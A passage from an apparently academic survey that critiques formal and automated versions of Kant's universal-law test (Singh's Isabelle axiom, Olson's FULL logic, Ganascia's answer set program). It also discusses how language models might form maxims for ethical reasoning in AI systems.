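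The third case comes from an old objection to Kant. Bill, who intends to murder Sara, knocks on your door and asks whether she is at home. She is, but you want to lie. If everyone lied to murderers, the objection goes, murderers would stop believing the answer and search the house, so the Formula of Universal Law would forbid the lie. Korsgaard replied in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that Bill is concealing his plan and supposes that you don't know who he is, so he has no reason to expect a lie even if everyone lies to murderers. Korsgaard accepts that this reply does not cover a murderer who announces his intentions, and holds that you should refuse to answer him.

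To reproduce the argument, Singh assumes that:

- protecting Sara requires Bill to believe she is out
- nobody believes a statement they think the speaker is uttering as a falsehood
- if everyone acts on a maxim, people expect anyone who believes they are in its circumstances to act on it

Isabelle again accepts a proof that the lie is permissible.

### Eight tests written by the developer

Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant and ran them on three systems. The plain deontic logic, included as a control, passes none. A system based on Moshe Kroy's *A Partial Formalization of Kant's Categorical Imperative* (1976) passes two, and Singh's own passes all eight. Singh implemented Kroy's formalization because Kroy had not. Its central rule is that if an act is permissible for someone, it is permissible for everyone.

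| Test | Plain logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula adds something to the plain logic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obligations apply to everyone alike | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | No | No | Yes |
| A duty to do A and a duty to do B equal a duty to do both | No | No | Yes |
| Acts that not everyone can do are prohibited | No | No | Yes |
| The system represents maxims, not just acts | No | No | Yes |
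| It can prohibit acts that rely on a convention | No | No | Yes |
| It can prohibit natural acts | No | No | Yes |

The perfect score is weak evidence, because Singh checked the system against these tests throughout its development. The plain logic could not have passed the first test, which requires a system to add something to that logic. A system also gets credit for being able to prohibit things, but none of the eight tests requires it not to prohibit an innocent act.

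### Why the printed axiom prohibits jokes

The definition of "well-formed" is much stricter than Singh intended. In this logic, C → G is false only when C is true and G is false. Its negation at every world therefore means that the circumstances always hold and the goal never comes about. Likewise, negating C → A(*s*) at every world means that *s* never does the act. The rest follows:

| For any maxim that is well-formed for *s* | At every world |
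|---|---|
| The circumstances hold | True |
| *s* does the act | False |
| The goal comes about | False |
| *s* wills the maxim | False |
| The maxim is effective for *s* | True, since willing and goal are both false |
| Everyone wills the maxim | False, since *s* does not |
| If everyone wills it, it is not effective | True, since the "if" part is false |
| The maxim is prohibited for *s* | True, by the axiom |

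So every well-formed maxim is prohibited, whatever it is about. The definition already excludes the possibility that everyone acts on the maxim, so the result does not depend on what would happen if they did. The axiom also does not cover most real wrongdoing. If the borrower makes the false promise at even one world, the borrower's maxim is not well-formed and the axiom does not apply.

Singh's printed proofs fit this diagnosis. Each one names the premises it uses:

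| Case | Premises the proof uses | Uses the axiom? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is prohibited | The maxim is well-formed, and its circumstances always hold | Yes |
| Joking is permissible | The maxim is well-formed, and it is a joke | No |
| Lying to the murderer is permissible | The murderer's maxim is well-formed, and the murderer is always at the door | No |

The proof about lying doesn't use the premise that the maxim is a lie or the convention of trust. If "lie" is replaced with "joke", the same steps prove that joking is prohibited.

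The two permissions have another problem, because Singh's axiom states when a maxim is prohibited but not when one is permissible, so a proof of permission has to rely on something else. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the joking premises and the axiom together prove that the joke is both permissible and prohibited. They therefore cannot all be true, and the proof of permission is vacuous. Singh does not print the formal definition of a joke, but the conflict probably arises because well-formedness makes the goal false at every world, while "the goal does not require belief", if it is another negated conditional, makes the goal true at some world.

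In the murderer case, the proof uses no premise about the liar's maxim. Singh explains in a comment that the proof does not use the common-sense assumptions because they are too weak to generate a prohibition. But failing to prove that an act is prohibited is different from proving that it is permissible. If coming to the door is the act or the goal in the murderer's maxim, the two premises that the proof does use contradict each other, because a well-formed maxim's act and goal never happen. Singh does not print that maxim, so readers cannot tell from the paper alone whether this is the conflict. Either way, Singh also assumes that the liar's maxim is well-formed. The axiom then prohibits that maxim, so the full set of premises is inconsistent with the axiom.

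### Why the consistency check missed it

Before adding the axiom, Singh used Nitpick, a program that searches for models and countermodels, to check whether it already followed from the plain logic. Nitpick found a countermodel with one person and one world, in which the maxim's circumstances hold, the person does not act and the goal is not achieved. Any countermodel to the axiom must have this pattern, because it must contain a well-formed maxim.

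After adding the axiom, Singh had Nitpick look for a model in which all the axioms are true, a check that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026) also use on another ethical theory in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*. For Singh's axioms, Nitpick found a model with two people and one world, which shows that the axioms do not contradict each other. But consistent axioms could still prohibit every well-formed maxim. The check also left out the premises that Singh later added for jokes and for the murderer, which is where the contradictions arise. With only one world, nobody could have acted differently, so the model shows little about how the axiom treats choices.

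The printed definitions also fail to support two of the passes in the table of tests. All five conditions of the logic still hold if anything possible in a context is obligatory there. Singh's axiom holds too, because it then requires people only to refrain from acts they never do. But if you can either keep a promise or break it, keeping it and breaking it are each obligatory, even though you can't do both. So the definitions allow obligations to contradict each other, and a duty to do A and a duty to do B are not the same as a duty to do both.

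These findings apply to the definitions as printed. Singh has published the source code, and if its definitions differ, the findings would need to be checked against them.

### What a repair would involve

The test would still be vacuous if the clause were changed to require only that the circumstances hold without the act at some world, and without the goal at some world. This change matches Singh's explanation that the circumstances should not contain the act or goal. But Singh defines willing a maxim as following it at every world, so the revised clause would still imply that *s* does not will the maxim.

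A formalization could instead assess willing one world at a time, as Singh's printed proof about lying appears to do. The argument about lying then works as intended, because in any world where everyone utters the falsehood, nobody believes it, and so the goal fails. This version needs both the definition of a lie and the convention of trust.

The axiom would still prohibit jokes if "prohibited" concerns only the act and its circumstances. The words of a joke can be paired with an impossible goal, such as making two plus two equal five. That goal fails when everyone says the words, so the axiom makes it obligatory not to say them, even as a joke. To avoid this, the prohibition has to apply to doing the act for a particular purpose, which is closer to Kant's idea that the test judges maxims.

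After any such change, all the results, including the eight tests, would have to be rerun, and new tests added for harmless maxims. The proof about lying should fail without the convention of trust. For the joke and the murderer, Nitpick should search for a model with several worlds in which the axiom and every premise hold and the maxim is not prohibited. Finding one would show that the premises are consistent and do not imply a prohibition, but proving that the maxim is permissible would still require a rule about when maxims are permissible. A repair could also use a different logic of conditional obligation. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL (Isabelle/HOL dataset)*, encoded another family of such logics in Isabelle and applied it to a puzzle in population ethics.

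### An Isabelle version that judges outcomes

Diekmann's separate treatment, written in German, is mainly an introduction to Isabelle that uses the categorical imperative as its example. Its approach is "extensional", meaning that it considers only the outwardly measurable results of an action. Two actions with the same results therefore count as the same action, even if the agents' purposes differ, whereas Korsgaard's practical contradiction requires telling them apart by purpose. From a general definition of the imperative, Diekmann derives that stealing is bad, that creating something valuable is good, that property may change hands only by consent and that taxes should treat everyone equally. Diekmann, who is self-taught in philosophy, calls the work a personal interpretation that partly contradicts Kant and the document an unstable development snapshot.

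## Can the test run without moral judgment in its inputs?

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, the computer scientist Taylor Olson presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL). Olson argues that it can be used to evaluate maxims without built-in moral rules, given enough non-moral facts about the world. Like Singh, Olson adopts the practical reading, which tests whether the act would still achieve its purpose.

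### The parts of FULL

FULL adds four expressions to ordinary logic:

- **Does(a, b):** agent *a* does action *b*. With "not" in front, *a* omits it.
- **Causes(X, Y):** doing or omitting an action, X, brings about Y.
- **Wills(a, Y):** *a* is committed to bringing about Y.
- **For(X, Y):** the maxim "I will do X in order to achieve Y".

"Permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply to whole maxims, so cutting someone open can be permissible for a surgeon and impermissible for a murderer. Six rules connect the expressions:

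| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| R1 | If X causes Y, then Y is true whenever X is |
| R2 | Nobody who wills Y also wills not-Y |
| R3 | If X implies Y, anyone who wills X also wills Y |
| R4 | Willing anything has preconditions, such as being alive |
| R5 | Acting on "X for Y" implies doing X and willing Y |
| R6 | Acting on "X for Y" implies that X causes Y |

FULL turns a maxim into a universal law by replacing the maxim's names with variables. The agent, and anyone or anything named in the purpose, becomes "every", while anyone named only in the act becomes "some". For example, if Karli plans to make a false promise to Jan to get money to travel, the universal law is that everyone who wills travel money makes a false promise to someone.

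The test assumes that Karli wills both her maxim and this law. The maxim is impermissible if this assumption and the background facts together imply a contradiction, and permissible otherwise.

### The false promise, step by step

Olson supplies three facts:

- **Fact 1:** Someone other than Karli wills travel money.
- **Fact 2:** A promise to repay gets someone travel money only if the other person believes it.
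- **Fact 3:** People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. Given fact 1, the law implies that somebody makes a false promise, so by R3 she wills that somebody does.
2. Given fact 3, this implies that nobody believes promises. By R3, she wills that too.
3. Given fact 2, it follows that promising gets nobody travel money. By R3, she wills that her own false promise does not cause her to have the money.
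4. By R2, she does not will that it does cause this.
5. She also wills her maxim, which by R6 implies that her false promise does cause her to have the money. By R3, she wills that it does.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

The verdict is right, but the proof doesn't need the universal law. Fact 3 implies that one false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust, and Karli's own maxim already includes a false promise. By R5 and R3, willing the maxim means willing that she makes it, and steps 2 to 6 follow even if nobody else lies. Fact 3 is also untrue, since people lie every day and others still lend them money. A weaker premise, that nobody would believe promises if everyone who wanted money made false ones, would make the proof depend on the universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such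 as "few" and "most" to express this.

### Murder for a job, and never helping

In Olson's second case, Karli murders Jan, a rival candidate, to be hired over Jan and hold the job securely. The facts are that murdering a rival achieves this only if nobody murders you, and that someone else wants to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, everyone murders anyone they want to be hired over. So somebody murders Karli, and murdering Jan does not get her a secure job.

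Here the universal law is necessary, but the result depends on Jan's name appearing in the purpose. Suppose Karli's purpose is to hold the job securely. Jan's name then appears only in the act, and the law becomes "everyone who wants to hold a job securely murders someone". It no longer follows that anyone murders Karli, so Olson's facts, adapted to the shorter purpose, do not produce the contradiction.

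In the third case, Karli never helps anyone, to have leisure time. Everyone wants leisure time, and nobody stays alive without some help from others. If everyone who wants leisure time refuses to help, Karli dies. But willing anything requires being alive, so she wills both to be alive and not to be alive.

Olson uses the type of contradiction to separate strict duties from wide ones. In the first two cases, Karli wills both that her act causes its purpose and that it does not, which gives a strict duty. In the third, the contradiction concerns a precondition of willing, which gives a wide duty to help sometimes and to some extent. But the printed definitions test only whether each pair of opposites follows from the premises. Contradictory premises entail everything, so under these definitions every forbidden maxim violates both kinds of duty. To tell the two apart, a program would have to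 check how a proof reaches its contradiction.

### Forbidding whatever has not happened yet

R3 is a standard rule of modal logic when "X implies Y" is a logical truth. Olson's proofs also apply it when the implication rests on facts about the world, such as the existence of another would-be traveller. Suppose Karli plans to earn her travel money by painting Jan's fence, and the facts record that she has not painted it:

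1. Anything implies a true statement, so her maxim implies that she does not paint the fence. By R3, willing the maxim means willing that she does not paint it.
2. By R5, her maxim also implies that she paints the fence. By R3, she wills that she does.
3. R2 rules out willing both, so there is a contradiction and the maxim is impermissible.

The same steps forbid any act that Karli has not done according to the facts, whatever its purpose. They also forbid pursuing any goal she has not reached, because R1, R5 and R6 together imply that anyone acting on a maxim achieves its purpose. For example, if the facts include that Karli has no travel money, FULL forbids every way of getting some.

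Olson's examples avoid this by not recording what Karli has left undone, but a machine choosing its next action would normally know that it has not acted yet. Adding times to FULL would help, because "Karli has not painted the fence by noon" is compatible with "Karli paints it at one o'clock".

Restricting R3 to logical truths would block the derivation, but it would also block all three of Olson's proofs, which use R3 to bring background facts into what Karli wills. A compromise would allow general laws, such as the one about disbelieved promises, and exclude particular facts. But the murder proof would then lose its premise that someone else wants to be hired over Karli. Someone would have to decide for each fact whether it stays the same in the imagined world.

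### A duty to help for the sake of leisure

FULL defines a maxim as obligatory if omitting its act for the same purpose is impermissible. Since it is impermissible, for the sake of leisure time, never to help others, Olson derives that Karli must help someone. But the formula keeps the purpose, so her duty is to help someone *for the sake of leisure time*, whereas Kant's duty is to make other people's happiness one of your ends.

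By R6, acting on this maxim also implies that helping causes leisure, although helping usually takes up time. If the facts include that helping does not give Karli leisure, then by R3 she wills both that it does and that it doesn't. FULL then classifies the maxim as both obligatory and impermissible.

### What it takes to prove an act permissible

A program can show that a maxim is impermissible by finding one contradiction, but to show that it is permissible, the program has to establish that no contradiction exists. FULL contains first-order logic, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide in every case whether a set of first-order statements leads to a contradiction. A search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none.

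In particular cases, a model finder such as Nitpick can settle the matter by finding a situation in which all the premises are true. That requires an account of what makes "Karli wills this" true in a situation, which Olson leaves to future work. Olson proves prohibitions and the duty to help, but claims without proof that the surgeon's maxim is permissible.

Without facts about how promising works, FULL finds no contradiction in false promises and permits them.

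Olson considers FULL's treatment of causation an improvement on Singh's. In Singh's definition, a maxim is effective if its goal comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim, which could be a coincidence. FULL has a separate expression for causation, but R1 is the only rule about what causation involves, and it requires only that the effect be present whenever the cause is. The modeller must therefore supply the causal claims. HERA instead calculates whether an effect would have occurred without the act, and Olson plans to explore that kind of causal model. Olson worked out the proofs by hand and reports no implementation of FULL.

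### Which description of the act counts?

Universal-law systems test the maxim they receive, and the same act can fit many maxims. Olson points out that Karli's murder of Jan is also the destruction of a collection of cells, and a maxim about destroying cells might pass. O'Neill, in *Acting on Principle*, quotes an older version of this objection, Elizabeth Anscombe's complaint that Kant's rule is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count" when constructing a maxim. Anscombe made the same complaint about utilitarianism.

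Barbara Herman answers that people learn "rules of moral salience" through their moral education. Sanwoolu (2025) explains in *Kantian deontology for AI* that these rules pick out the features of a situation that need moral attention but don't determine whether the act is wrong. Perhaps a machine could learn them too, but its inputs would then contain moral judgment. Olson accepts that FULL may reduce but not eliminate the need for people to supply moral intuitions, since Herman and O'Neill argue that choosing a description likely requires moral judgment.

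Singh gives an example of a bad description. A man's maxim is to marry another man so that they can share their lives, and the only circumstance it names is that he is a man. Critics of Kant worry that this maxim fails because there would be no sexual reproduction if all men acted on it. Kantians often reply that the maxim should begin "When I love a man". Choosing that version requires knowing why people marry.

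A wrongdoer can also tailor a maxim to pass the test. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." Few people have that name, so their lies would leave trust largely intact. One reply is that lenders in such a world would know about the law and refuse to believe anyone called John Doe. But this assumes that lenders can check names, and someone has to supply that fact too.

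FULL leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent tailoring, but a maxim can also be tailored through a narrow purpose. If Karli makes a false promise to get money for repairing a bassoon, the universal law covers only people who want money for that purpose. With a realistic premise about trust, their few false promises would do little damage, and her maxim would pass.

The test can also reject innocent maxims. "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th" fails because banks could not pay everyone on the same day. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) argues that adding suitable conditions to such maxims lets them pass without letting bad ones through. A program would need a way to distinguish those conditions from John Doe's.

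### Rules with exceptions

Sanwoolu discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Causing pain is wrong, but legal punishment is an exception, unless the person was unjustly convicted. If these rules are written as strict implications, they contradict each other as soon as someone is punished. Nonmonotonic logic avoids this by letting the exceptions override the general rule.

Powers suggested such a logic for Kant's test, but Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, note that his proposals remained abstract. Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, ran a program on the case of the murderer at the door. The program uses answer set programming, in which a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit the rules. A rule can apply because something else has not been proved.

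In Ganascia's Kantian version, if I adopt lying as a maxim, so does everyone else. The program also requires a world in which I can trust at least one person, so I must tell the truth. Another version follows Kant's critic Benjamin Constant, who held that we owe the truth only to people who deserve it. In every solution to that version, I lie. But the program determines that the murderer does not deserve the truth by comparing consequences that the programmer has ranked by how bad they are.

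A default such as "people usually believe promises" requires only factual knowledge. Deciding who deserves the truth is a moral judgment, even when it is written as an exception.

### Who supplies the facts?

Olson defends the premise that somebody else wants travel money by saying that Karli can never be certain that nobody does. That describes what Karli knows, but the proof uses the premise as a fact about the world.

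If Kahn is right in *Maxim Tokens and Maxim Types* that the test applies to a particular person adopting a maxim on a particular occasion, verdicts can vary with people's abilities and beliefs. Kant argued that suicide from self-love is wrong because the purpose of self-love is to prolong life. In Kahn's example, someone who shares this belief cannot will the suicide maxim as a law of nature, but someone who regards self-love as a product of evolution with no such purpose can. A program that uses one set of facts for everybody would give both people the same verdict.

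Tae Wan Kim, John Hooker and Thomas Donaldson propose in *Taking Principles Seriously* and related work that machine learning supply the facts and modal logic supply the principles. In one of their examples, a thief cannot rationally believe that he could still steal a watch if everyone with his reasons did the same, because shops would tighten security.

In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, McDonald (2022) objected that imagining such a world went far beyond the pattern recognition that neural networks were good at. This objection is now outdated because language models can describe such worlds on request. Better factual predictions do not resolve McDonald's other objection, that it takes ethical insight to recognize what makes someone a person and when someone is being used merely as a means.

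### Turning a situation into a maxim

Singh proposes an "ethics engine" with three parts: a parser that translates a situation into a maxim, the universal-law test, and a second parser that turns the verdict into an instruction. Singh built only the test. For a drone deciding whether to attack, the first parser might produce a maxim of bombing a factory beside a hospital during a war in order to end it early, but whether to mention the hospital is already a moral question. Singh suggests that future systems could use heuristics for "moral closeness" or learn maxims from data.

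Sanwoolu tried maxim formation with Google's language model Gemini, without connecting it to a prover. The case was a man called Harry who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first suggested that his maxim was to use the oven even though it wastes energy, and failed it. When Sanwoolu asked for alternatives, it offered three:

| Harry's maxim | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Use whatever appliances are available, however inefficient | Likely fails |
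| Use this oven because he cannot afford a better one | Could pass or fail |
| Use it just this once, while working towards a more sustainable solution | More likely to pass |

Sanwoolu sees this as evidence that a language model can simulate sensitivity to context. It also shows that the verdict on Harry depends on which maxim the model picks, and the story doesn't include his reason for using the oven. A prover placed after the model would check the reasoning from the chosen maxim, but it could not check whether Harry acted on that maxim.

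AI agents now formalize very large mathematical proofs, so writing the formulas for Kant's test is becoming easier than choosing the definitions and the maxim.

Sanwoolu argues that language models have a functional equivalent of practical judgment, the human ability to connect particular cases with general rules. Sanwoolu's evidence is that they use context to distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down". But a model can tell two meanings of a word apart without knowing which facts matter morally. Sanwoolu also proposes training models on examples of how a Kantian agent forms and tests maxims. This might work, but the people who choose the examples would supply the moral judgment.

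### Passing the test and acting from duty

For Kant, an action has moral worth only if the agent does it out of respect for the moral law. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices to attract customers does what duty requires, but his action has no moral worth. A machine that runs the universal-law test because its designers built it to seems to be in a similar position.

Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems lack the free will and autonomy that Kantian moral agency requires, but argues that alignment does not need them. A child who tells the truth out of obedience does the right thing before becoming a full moral agent. Likewise, we can require an AI system to act only on maxims that pass the test without praising or blaming it for the result. Some philosophers argue that because AI lacks moral agency, duty-based standards don't apply to it at all, but Sanwoolu replies that these standards can still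 constrain its behavior.

This is a good reply if the aim is to stop machines from doing impermissible things. It does not meet Olson's more ambitious aim of having artificial agents do the right thing for the right reasons. It also leaves open what a machine's maxim is. The test needs the purpose behind an act, and Sanwoolu acknowledges that AI systems form and test maxims without human-like intentions. If a hospital tells a robot to withhold a drug, the purpose could be the hospital's reason for the order or the robot's instruction to obey it, and the two maxims may get different verdicts.
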